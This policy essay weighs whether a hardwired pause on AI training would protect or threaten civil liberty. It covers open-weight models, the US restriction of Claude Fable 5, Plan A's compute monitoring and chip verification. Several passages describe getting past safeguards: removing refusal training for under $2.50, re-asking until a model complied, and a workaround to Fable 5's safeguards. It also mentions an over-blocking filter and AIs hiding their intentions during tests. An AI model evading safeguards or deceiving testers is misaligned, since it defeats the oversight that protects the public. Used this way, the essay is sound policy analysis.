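The premise that developers lose control of published weights is the strongest of the four. Once a company can no longer monitor users or update the model, the main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. AISI notes that users with the weights can often undo this training easily. According to Knaan Harpaz, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in under an hour on one chip for less than $2.50.

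Some users wouldn't even need to do that. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

Regulation has not solved the problem either. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Knaan Harpaz says that researchers have no promising way to make published weights resist tampering. AISI is less pessimistic, saying that no current approach guarantees safety but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination.

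### The American restriction of Claude Fable 5

The American order against Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of what a government does while training continues. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for cyber defence.

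On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

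The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this, saying the method led Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but its account is more specific than the government's public one. If Anthropic is right, the order cut off access to an ability that people could easily find elsewhere.

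The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Department said it could reimpose the restrictions. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Some European lawmakers described the US government's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

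The government acted on one company, which could switch its model off, and no one's computer was searched. But the episode shows how restrictions on closed models can lead to closer monitoring of their users. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to defeat its safeguards, and it later added a filter that blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

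Other companies monitor users too. Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police, and the user later committed a mass shooting in Canada.

A hardwired pause would not end this kind of monitoring, since existing closed models would stay in service. It might even reduce some people's privacy. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine shares nothing with a developer. If a pause prevents new open-weight models, that person can keep using an older one but will have to accept a company's monitoring to use anything better.

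### Whether governments would have to watch users

A government can't switch off an open-weight model the way it switched off Fable 5. It could order websites to remove the file, require internet providers to block or report transfers, and make possession a crime. But people could still pass copies around on hard drives, and small changes to the weights would defeat a simple check for matching files. Enforcement would then depend on informants, searches of computers, or software that reports what each computer is running. Supporters of a pause are right that this would be very intrusive.

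A government could also avoid searching private computers for model files by letting companies train stronger models but forbidding them to publish the weights, as Plan A would from 2030. This rule would apply to the same large firms as a pause, but people could still use the new models through the companies that made them.

Under a ban on publication, the weights would still exist, and someone could steal them. Knaan Harpaz cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that no leading AI company was close to being able to keep out the most capable state hackers. A stolen model that reaches the internet is as hard to recall as a published one. A pause does better because a model that no one has trained can't leak. But companies can reduce the risk of theft by improving their security, which would make this advantage smaller.

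Governments could also reduce the harm that dangerous models do. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as a sign that the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful hacking abilities away from criminals. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards.

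However, repairs have to reach users quickly. When developers of open-source software fix a flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Developers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it without monitoring anyone. But organisations that take weeks to install updates would remain exposed.

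AISI's results give some reason to think good defences still matter. In its main simulated network, an attack took 32 steps, and GLM-5.2 followed the path of a leading closed model to step 11 before stalling. The simulation had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. Cost is unlikely to deter attackers, since a long run in the simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

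One defence against biological weapons is to check orders for DNA. A person who uses a model to design a dangerous virus still needs physical material, and companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known pathogens. This requires monitoring those companies' customers, but not everyone who uses AI. It works only if nearly all suppliers take part, and it becomes harder if people can order a sequence in harmless-looking pieces or make DNA themselves.

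Legal liability also avoids general monitoring because courts act after harm occurs. It gives developers a reason to test a model before publishing it. But it does little to deter a developer abroad or an anonymous attacker, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

These defences are most likely to work against ordinary cybercrime, where victims can recover and defenders can learn from each attack. They look much weaker against a rare attack that could kill millions. They would also do little against the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, a superintelligent AI that acts against people on its own, but watching users would probably fail against that too. A government that expected a downloadable superintelligence would have good reason to stop its creation, but it would do so for survival rather than to avoid surveillance. The surveillance argument applies most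 clearly to less powerful models that are still dangerous enough to overwhelm other defences.

### Why timing matters

A pause does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. If one of them turns out to be dangerous, a government must still choose between watching users and accepting harm, and the public also bears the burdens of the pause.

Raschka found that the open-weight model Ergo matched Fable 5's score for general ability when Amazon published the weights on 1 December, less than six months after Fable 5's release. If the lag in cybersecurity stays at six to seven months, open-weight models will reach the hacking ability of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in December 2026 or early January 2027. But AISI cautions that past results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

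If the projection is roughly right, it is already too late for a pause to keep Mythos 5's abilities from becoming widely available, but a pause could still prevent the publication of stronger models. The argument is therefore strongest if today's open-weight models are tolerable and the next few generations would not be, though no one knows whether that is the case.

Waiting for proof of danger leaves governments little time. Suppose a closed model turns out to be dangerous on the day of its release, and open-weight developers are six months behind. Governments would have six months to agree on a pause and begin enforcing it. Under the timetable in Scher and colleagues' draft, officials would need about 100 days after the agreement took effect just to register clusters of 100 chips. Starting a pause before anyone has shown the danger avoids this rush, but people would have to give up stronger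 models on weaker evidence.

Existing models may become more capable too. Knaan Harpaz acknowledges that a model can give better answers by "thinking longer" on ordinary hardware, without further training on a large cluster. If this continues to work well, a limit on training will address a shrinking share of the danger.

### What happens if only one country pauses

A pause in the United States alone could backfire. Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the best closed models in December. If American companies stopped training and Moonshot kept its pace, it would catch up with them in early 2027. Its later models could then be the strongest in the world, and anyone could download them. The American government would have given up its companies' lead and would still have to decide whether to stop its own citizens from using foreign models.

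The United States would have few good ways to restrict downloaded models. Alexander thinks forbidding American companies to host Chinese open-weight models would not be very effective, but a Chinese ban on producing them would be. He adds that foreign companies usually comply when the United States orders them to block American users. But people with some technical skill can get around such a block, and they are also the most likely to run their own models.

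Moonshot might not keep its pace, however. Companies that are behind can learn from those ahead, for instance by training their models on a stronger model's answers. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to make more discoveries themselves. No one has measured how much this would slow them.

A limit on hardware is easier to extend across borders than a ban on training. Knaan Harpaz argues that a halt in chip production would affect China because the most advanced factories depend on ASML's machines. He also thinks China might accept a mutual freeze, since it is behind in chips and its leaders fear losing control. But he admits that China might refuse, and that this could lead to confrontation, including military conflict.

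Stopping chip production would leave existing chips in use. In January 2026, the world had enough chips for 500 clusters of 30,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, each cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. Knaan Harpaz expects a shortage of new chips to constrain open-weight developers more than the leading closed ones. That may be true of small groups that buy or rent chips on the open market, but it is less convincing for Amazon, which publishes Ergo's weights and owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. To stop new open-weight models, governments would also have to limit training in existing data centres.

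### What would make a pause the freer option

A stricter limit on training prevents more dangerous models, but officials have to supervise more people to enforce it. Aguirre's caps would affect few people outside the largest companies, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would also reach universities and AI researchers.

A simple formula helps to compare these costs. Let *S* be the loss of freedom from widespread monitoring of personal computers, and *C* the loss from the pause itself, including its enforcement and the models that people never get to use. Let *p* be the probability of such monitoring if training continues, and *r* the probability that it happens despite a pause. Considering only freedom, the pause is better if:

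(*p* − *r*) × *S* > *C*

If *p* is 50% and *r* is 30%, for example, the monitoring would have to be more than five times as bad as the pause for the pause to be worthwhile. If *r* fell to 10%, the monitoring would have to be only more than 2.5 times as bad. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, but the formula shows that supporters have to show both that surveillance is likely without a pause and that a pause would make it much less likely.

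For that to be true, several things would have to hold:

- The pause would have to begin before developers publish a model dangerous enough for governments to search for copies. Otherwise *r* stays high.
- It would have to bind the countries where the leading open-weight developers work, which at present means at least China and the United States.
- A ban on publishing weights would have to be inadequate, for example because companies can't protect their models from theft. If such a ban works, it avoids the same surveillance and lets people use stronger models.
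- Patches, DNA screening and other defences would have to leave more harm than governments are willing to accept.
- Inspectors would have to be able to enforce the pause at large sites for as long as it lasts. If better algorithms made dangerous training possible on home computers, the pause could end up requiring the monitoring it was meant to prevent.
- Governments would have to refrain from monitoring users anyway. A cap on training doesn't stop them, and an agency set up to enforce it might seek wider powers.

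The case of Fable 5 is only of limited help in estimating *p*, because the government could achieve its aim by giving orders to one company. A better test will come when an open-weight model matches Mythos 5 at hacking, perhaps within weeks. The surveillance argument will look weaker if governments respond mainly by strengthening defences, as the Five Eyes agencies have advised, and stronger if they begin to restrict what people may download or run.

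## Letting training continue under government supervision

A government can forbid companies to publish model weights without stopping them from training. Plan A, the most detailed version of this middle position, combines such a ban with close supervision of training. The AI Futures Project released it on 9 July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, under the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of the six authors put the chance of the plan happening at between 3% and 15%.

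### How Plan A would work

The plan is told as a story that runs from 2027 to 2040. In 2029 an American president proposes a deal to China, which accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. For the first year both countries stop all new training runs, while companies keep selling access to existing models. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their purchases. Within the year, governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents by then.

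That threshold is 175 times as high as the 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft, so at first Plan A would affect almost no universities. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that in later stages, chip makers would sell only to licensed customers. The two countries would also move nearly all chips, old and new, into secure data centres that each side's auditors could enter.

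Alexander says governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, while in the scenario each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Even 1% would be a lot of compute, because the plan projects so much growth before 2029. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the total is 280 million, and 1% of that is 2.8 million, nearly a fifth of all the AI compute that existed in January 2026.

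Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train and sell models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify what those companies were doing. In about 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising. Researchers then use these systems to work on alignment, and a careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

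Companies would also have to publish almost everything about how they train their models. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead ban publishing much of the same research. Kokotajlo argues that openness lets outsiders notice unsafe methods and see exactly which values a company is putting into its AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* similarly argues that people could learn which techniques are frightening and stop using them.

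Requiring companies to publish their methods is also meant to make up for the end of new open-weight models. No one could download the latest model, but any company with enough chips could build a comparable one. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less hopeful, because a less idealistic government could ban open weights without requiring companies to publish their methods.

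### The power to halt each other's chips

Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually use cryptographic software to stop the chips in any data centre from working. Alexander says cruder kill switches could be used until that technology is ready. The plan adds a backstop called mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's military could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them to prevent their capture. The reverse would happen in Mongolia.

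This arrangement exists because compute keeps growing during the slowdown. If the deal failed after several years, a new race could start with ten or a hundred times as many chips as the old one. Destroying the new data centres would return both countries roughly to where they began.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the plan, objects that the plan explains how each country could cripple the other but not how they would settle disputes before that point. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make models learn on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives way. The essay contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect incoming missiles. No instrument can similarly detect when AI development has become dangerous,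 so a government might halt the chips to gain some unrelated advantage.

Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to impose and that even a loose deal would be better than the present situation. He invited critics to propose a better system. But the objection matters for liberty as well as diplomacy, because people who rely on AI for their work would depend on the restraint of a foreign government in addition to their own. A fixed cap on chips leaves the two countries less to argue about once they agree on the number, though they could still accuse each other of cheating.

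### Why the plan doesn't simply stop training

Alexander gives several reasons for not pausing much longer than Plan A does. Arms-control agreements tend to fall apart, as those between the United States and Russia did. A country might be training a military AI on hidden chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms might also let a university-sized cluster train a dangerous model. At that point no country could verify that the others were complying, and preventing this might take measures that look authoritarian. Alexander adds that delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI could help counter, such as engineered pandemics. Given these risks, he thinks a delay could last decades but not centuries.

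Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated that Plan A had a 72% chance of preventing an AI takeover, compared with 25% for an unrestrained race. He stressed that he had little confidence in the exact numbers. Hamamoto's summary has no figure for Plan S, the project's name for an indefinite halt, so these estimates don't show that supervised training is safer than a pause.

In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one author wrote that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". In the same discussion, an author called dismantling the chip supply chain "plausibly as good or better", but worried that 100,000 hidden chips might give a large advantage in a world that had given up AI, though they would give little in a world full of supervised AI.

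### Alexander's estimate of the burden

Several critics described Plan A as an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the plan's chip rules resemble American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these drugs and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also show that they are secure. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only about $14, and few people would call the result a dictatorship. He expects chips to be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

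Kokotajlo estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by how annoying their regulations are to work under. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent, which the usual 30% yearly fall in the price of computing power would soon offset. He estimates that the monitoring equipment would make up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

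Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he wrote parts of Plan A and has recommended grants to groups developing its monitoring technology. He does, however, disclose the three guesses behind his percentiles:

| Who estimated | Burden now | Burden under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 40th percentile | 75th percentile |
| A chip expert he consulted | 20th percentile | 95th percentile |
| The AI model Claude Fable | 60th percentile | 97th percentile |

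The expert's estimate implies an increase about twice as large as either of the others. All three support the view that chip companies would face heavy but familiar regulation.

But such a percentile measures the burden on companies, while the surveillance objection is about their customers. An aircraft maker can work under very strict rules without anyone learning what passengers talk about. The comparison with medicines gives critics some support, though, because that system does keep records on individual patients. Alexander mentions that pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The equivalent for AI would be a record of what each person used it for.

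Alexander accepts two drawbacks, the end of new open-weight models and a possible temporary tax on phones and laptops if their production grows far beyond today's level.

### The chip-sale rules of January 2026

Alexander also argues that the government has already adopted much stricter rules than people realise. He lists five controls on chip makers and says the Trump administration quietly enacted all of them in January 2026, six months before Plan A came out. As far as he knows, none of the people warning about Plan A had mentioned these controls.

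The rule exists, but it covers much less than his account suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. Officials used to review these exports with a presumption of denial. Since 15 January they have reviewed applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

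| Alexander's description | What the rule requires for these exports |
|---|---|
| Chip makers check who their customers are | The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military use, weapons programmes or banned parties |
| Customers check their own customers | The exporter submits the buyer's screening procedures and a list of remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places |
| No one discloses model weights without informing the government | Cloud providers may not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission |
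| Chip makers certify physical security | The exporter describes the buyer's physical security |
| A third-party laboratory tests all chips | An independent American laboratory checks every shipment, but may test a sample from each batch |

Alexander describes the types of control fairly well, apart from the testing of every chip, but doesn't say where they apply. The rule imposes none of these duties on a company that sells the same chips to a data centre in Texas. It also made some exports easier, which may explain why people worried about domestic surveillance didn't object. The bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

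The rule is still evidence that an agency can run such checks with existing methods. It is also a warning, because export-control law let the bureau impose the conditions without first asking for public comment. The government would probably need a different legal basis to extend them to American buyers, but it would already have the forms and inspectors.

Under one of the conditions, the computing power of any chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. Officials can check this from shipping records without asking what anyone computes.

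### Who could read people's conversations

The critical essay's strongest objection concerns inference. Under Plan A, almost all AI would run in monitored data centres, where inspectors would attach optical taps to copy the signals passing through the cables. According to the essay, governments would have physical access to the unencrypted traffic. It would then be technically trivial to read almost anything that people ask an AI or that it answers.

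The harm would depend on how much of people's lives passes through those cables. In Plan A's scenario, AI and robots do about 20% of all work by economic value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. By then the traffic would include business plans, engineering designs, legal advice and election strategy. The essay asks whether readers would accept a government with physical access to every file on their computers.

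The plan is meant to protect customers. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that people obviously need privacy when they talk to ChatGPT and that total transparency applies only to research. Alexander says the plan calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, which means companies don't store what users write or what the model replies.

According to the essay, though, the plan caps the compute that may run under each level of protection:

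| Protection for users | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed zero data retention | 100,000 |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million |
| No such protection | 100 billion |

The essay does not define the middle category, in which companies may presumably keep a random part of the traffic. The numbers fit the scale of Plan A, which projects 60 billion H100-equivalents of AI compute worldwide in 2034. The two protected categories together could cover at most 0.17% of that total, and the fully protected one less than 0.0002%. Kokotajlo did not dispute the caps in his reply.

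The middle category is large in absolute terms. Its hundred million H100-equivalents are more than six times all the AI compute in the world in January 2026, or one for every 80 people alive, and could support a great deal of ordinary conversation. The guaranteed category would have one H100-equivalent for every 80,000 people, which could support only limited use or fairly weak models. The most capable systems, which people would need for serious work, would mostly run without protection.

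The essay also points out that Plan A has elaborate ways to stop a country from leaving the deal, but few to make a government respect users' privacy. Governments could drop the privacy protections and keep the rest of the plan. Another participant in the discussion argued more generally that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that gives more of it to those in charge, who have every reason to choose the second. The two governments would check each other for secret training, but neither would gain much by reporting the other for reading its own citizens' conversations.

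Kokotajlo replied that the other plans his group had considered, apart from Plan S, would be even worse for surveillance, because a few companies in one or two countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He also said that Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention. When someone objected that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually but thought stronger defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

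This concession is significant because two of the plan's largest costs to liberty may not be essential to it. But Kokotajlo was writing quickly and gave no revised caps. Opening the weights would also weaken the control over dangerous models that draws many supporters to the plan.

He also conceded that only Plan S could "seriously claim to be less scary" on surveillance. He is the leading advocate of supervised training, yet he accepts that stopping may be preferable in this respect. He was comparing whole plans, however, so this does not settle whether a halt is better overall.

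Other participants questioned whether Plan A would change much for most users. One noted that the American government can in theory already spy on conversations with closed models, and with open ones running on large cloud servers, so the main loss would fall on the few people who run models themselves. The essay's author answered that medium-sized companies also use open weights on their own servers, and that some providers sell private access to them. The author compared the benefit to that of strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it. If enough ordinary people have a private option, using it doesn't mark anyone as suspicious, and others can switch to it when they need to.

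Another participant pointed out that companies act as a check on government access to data. The government can now demand stored conversations if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but to abuse that power, officials would have to deceive the company that holds them. A tap that gives the government direct access removes this check.

### What inspectors need to know

Kokotajlo's concession reflects a difference in what inspectors must find out. To enforce a ban on a machine, they need to find out only whether it exists, but if the law bans only some uses, they have to find out what the machine is doing. The more finely a rule separates good uses from bad ones, the more inspectors must learn about the people using the chips.

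Some hardwired pauses also require more than counting chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would have to tell training from inference, the same task that Plan A sets for its first year. A flat limit can be enforced by counting alone only if it removes the chips or lets people use the permitted ones as they like.

From 2030, Plan A also requires regulators to judge how capable each new model is and which methods are safe, because training is legal up to the ceiling. A critic in the discussion of the announcement imagined an Indian company with a new training method that makes its models subtly smarter. India's regulator approves the method, and academics warn an American agency that has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time officials talk to each other, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. The critic trusted governments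 more to control chips, factories and lithography machines than to supervise training.

Proposals for a slower pace also vary in how much inspectors would need to know. Enforcing the ban on dangerous uses or the speed limit on automated AI development in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* would require knowing what people are asking models to do. Enforcing a delay before training, like Anthropic's six weeks, would require only checking that no large run has started.

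The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for American regulation:

1. Companies temporarily use all their compute to serve customers, which amounts to a pause in training.
2. They use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
3. They may use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
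4. They keep the estimated danger from their work below a limit, such as a 1% risk to humanity's survival each month.

The group prefers the fourth option in principle because it would reward companies for becoming safer, not just slower. But the group acknowledges that this option is more vulnerable to a malicious government, since no one could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Limits on compute apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government can't easily use them to punish one it dislikes. This is close to the main argument for content-neutral limits, although the group would rather supervise training than stop it.

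Even the second option requires some inspection of how computing power is used. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data and count the work as serving a customer. The group would therefore place auditors inside AI companies, with about the same access as employees.

| Rule | What inspectors need to find out |
|---|---|
| No AI chips | Whether anyone has or makes them |
| Cap on chips per owner | How many chips each owner has, and where |
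| Existing models only (Scher and colleagues, or Plan A's first year) | Whether each job is training or inference |
| Minimum share of compute for customers | How a company divides its compute, and whether its customers are genuine |
| Training below a capability ceiling (Plan A from 2030) | How developers train each model, and what it can do |
| Limits on AI use in AI research | What people are asking the model to do |
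| Limit on estimated risk | Nearly everything about a company's work, followed by a judgement |

### Checking chips without reading conversations

Technology could make some of these inspections much less intrusive. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which taps record the traffic and a simple security device commits the operator to that record, so no one can change it later. Other machines then repeat a random sample of the work in a closed environment and compare the results. The two countries would not need a chip they both trust. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly suggests running private checks in a data centre that both sides have verified, and thinks this kind of verification could be possible within a few years.

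Random checks work because a large training run involves a huge number of computations. Suppose inspectors check a fraction *f* of all jobs, and a cheat hides *n* prohibited ones among them. The chance that every prohibited job escapes is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If inspectors check one job in a thousand and a cheat needs to run 5,000 prohibited jobs, the chance that inspectors check none of them is about 0.7%. The other 999 jobs in every thousand would never go to the checking facility, and even the sampled jobs need not reach a human reader if the facility releases only a pass or a fail.

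With this method, inspectors choose the sample afterwards, so the operator has to keep the original data until they do. It could delete everything else within hours or days, but it couldn't promise to store nothing.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost. Taps on the much faster connections inside it would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of capturing all of it.

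Another approach is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted and attests to which program it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that users must trust the chip's manufacturer, that protection against skilled physical attacks is limited, and that current versions are typically unsuitable for the largest models. The workshop also discussed zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model produced an answer while keeping the question and answer secret. Such proofs take far more computation than the work they check, so they would be better suited to checking occasional samples than every conversation.

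If these methods mature, they could remove most of the difference between counting chips and checking that nobody uses them for training. A pause that allows inference would benefit as much as Plan A would. The methods would help much less with rules about what users want. A proof that an approved model answered a question doesn't show whether the answer helped someone design a better AI or a weapon. A program could scan for forbidden topics and alert a human only when it finds one, but it would still have to process every conversation, and an official would have to decide what it looks for.

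The equipment also has to protect people from their own government. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that careless use of network taps could harm users' privacy and says technical measures may reduce the harm. But most of these systems are designed to let rival countries check each other without exposing secrets. If both governments agreed to switch off the protection for users, they could still check each other.

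One participant in the discussion of the critical essay thought competition might help protect privacy. The participant expected European governments to want to use AI for state secrets without letting one another listen, so they might build reliable joint audits. Companies under those audits could then offer the same privacy to the public. The essay's author doubted that Europe would extend this privacy to foreigners, and expected more from small private companies. Under Plan A, those companies could no longer build their services on new open-weight models.

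## The argument that compute limits endanger liberty

A hardwired pause would give someone the power to decide who may own AI chips and how many, even if inspectors never read a conversation. Many critics consider that power the main danger of a pause. They expect governments to use it against opponents, keep it after the emergency has passed and grant exceptions to their friends. They also doubt that a pause could work without an authority that reaches into every country.

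### Control of chips as political power

Banks, hospitals, newspapers, engineers and political campaigns can all use the same AI chips, so an authority that can withhold the chips has power over all of them. This is one reason critics reject comparisons with uranium. The authority could punish opponents without censoring anyone, for example by delaying a delivery to a broadcaster that had criticised the government, or by finding faults in the paperwork of a data centre whose owner had funded the opposition. Others would notice and become more careful about opposing the government.

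Critics think compute limits would create unusually large power because the controls must be strict enough to stop determined companies and countries, and because the economy depends on computing. They also worry that where courts, elections and the press are already weakening, a leader who gains control of computing could use it to stay in office. Some critics consider a permanent dictatorship potentially worse than extinction, since it could involve vast suffering.

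Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, shares much of this concern but supports efforts to slow AI when safety requires it. In a 2026 essay, he expresses relatively little concern about regulation within one country. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies still compete to make them. A national AI regulator could likewise tell developers to stop or go ahead without controlling any powerful AI itself.

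No neutral body can approve new AI models for rival countries. International inspectors might have to study a new American model's most sensitive methods before approving it, and the United States would assume that those methods would soon reach China. Governments could avoid this problem by sharing everything in a joint project, or one country could gain overwhelming military power and impose limits on the rest. Either way, a single authority could end up with the most powerful AI.

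This pressure comes mostly from approving further development. A halt with no approved development gives rivals no reason to share secrets or run a joint project, so it may concentrate less power. But it has no obvious end, and Carlsmith thinks a good plan also needs a way to do safety research and eventually resume development.

The usual reply is that the present course concentrates power too. Scher and colleagues expect a private company, perhaps with government agencies, to build superintelligence under little public oversight. If its makers managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic or military power. Scott Alexander describes a more gradual route in Astral Codex Ten. One company could come to dominate AI as Google came to dominate search, and collect all the income that now goes to workers. Its government might then slowly merge with the company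 or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government.

In *Press Play To Continue*, a 2026 essay against a pause, Leicht takes a more favourable view of the existing industry. Several private companies lead it and must compete for staff and customers, which gives the public some protection from each of them. The small gaps between leading developers support this view for now, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if one company's AI began to improve itself very quickly.

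The dangers of an AI race are a reason to compare two risks, but they don't make an authority over chips any safer. A more direct answer to the concern about liberty is that a halt would deny stronger AI to the authority as well, so officials would control access to today's models rather than to a superintelligence.

That answer works only if governments obey their own rule. Governments tightly restricted civilian use of nuclear technology while racing each other to build weapons. A pause that exempted armies and intelligence agencies would leave them with better AI than everyone else. Rivalry between the United States and China would help hold both governments to the rule, because each would have a strong motive to look for the other's secret military project.

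A pause would also protect some of the leading companies' power, because the draft agreement would let them keep selling models trained with far more compute than a newcomer could legally use.

### Whether a temporary ban would end

Some moratoria on technology have been short. In 1974 biologists suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them, and lifted the pause three years later.

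Other pauses have lasted. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but a 1963 treaty permanently banned tests above ground. Many countries still forbid human cloning and the editing of genes that children would inherit, with no date for lifting the bans. Germany's case is closest to what critics fear. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a wider policy of closing all its nuclear plants.

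Strict rules can have the same effect without a formal ban. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, yet nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, in part because regulators could keep adding requirements. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* calls this tendency a regulatory ratchet, in which sensible safeguards create an apparatus that then expands. Its examples are financial rules after 2008 and aviation rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

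The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026) that the word "pause" is misleading because it suggests that researchers will soon find reliable ways to control powerful AI, which he sees little reason to expect. If the rules last as long as regulators remain concerned, they could last a very long time. He adds that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, so a ban on powerful AI would slow the control research that is supposed to allow the ban to be lifted.

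Critics give several other reasons to expect a long ban. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions during tests. People who fear for their jobs could defend the ban after safety researchers had lost interest in it. Governments might also fear the consequences of lifting it. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose notes that the computing power available for a given price had been doubling every 2.5 years. After a ten-year ban on training, developers could suddenly use 16 times as much computing power for the same money.

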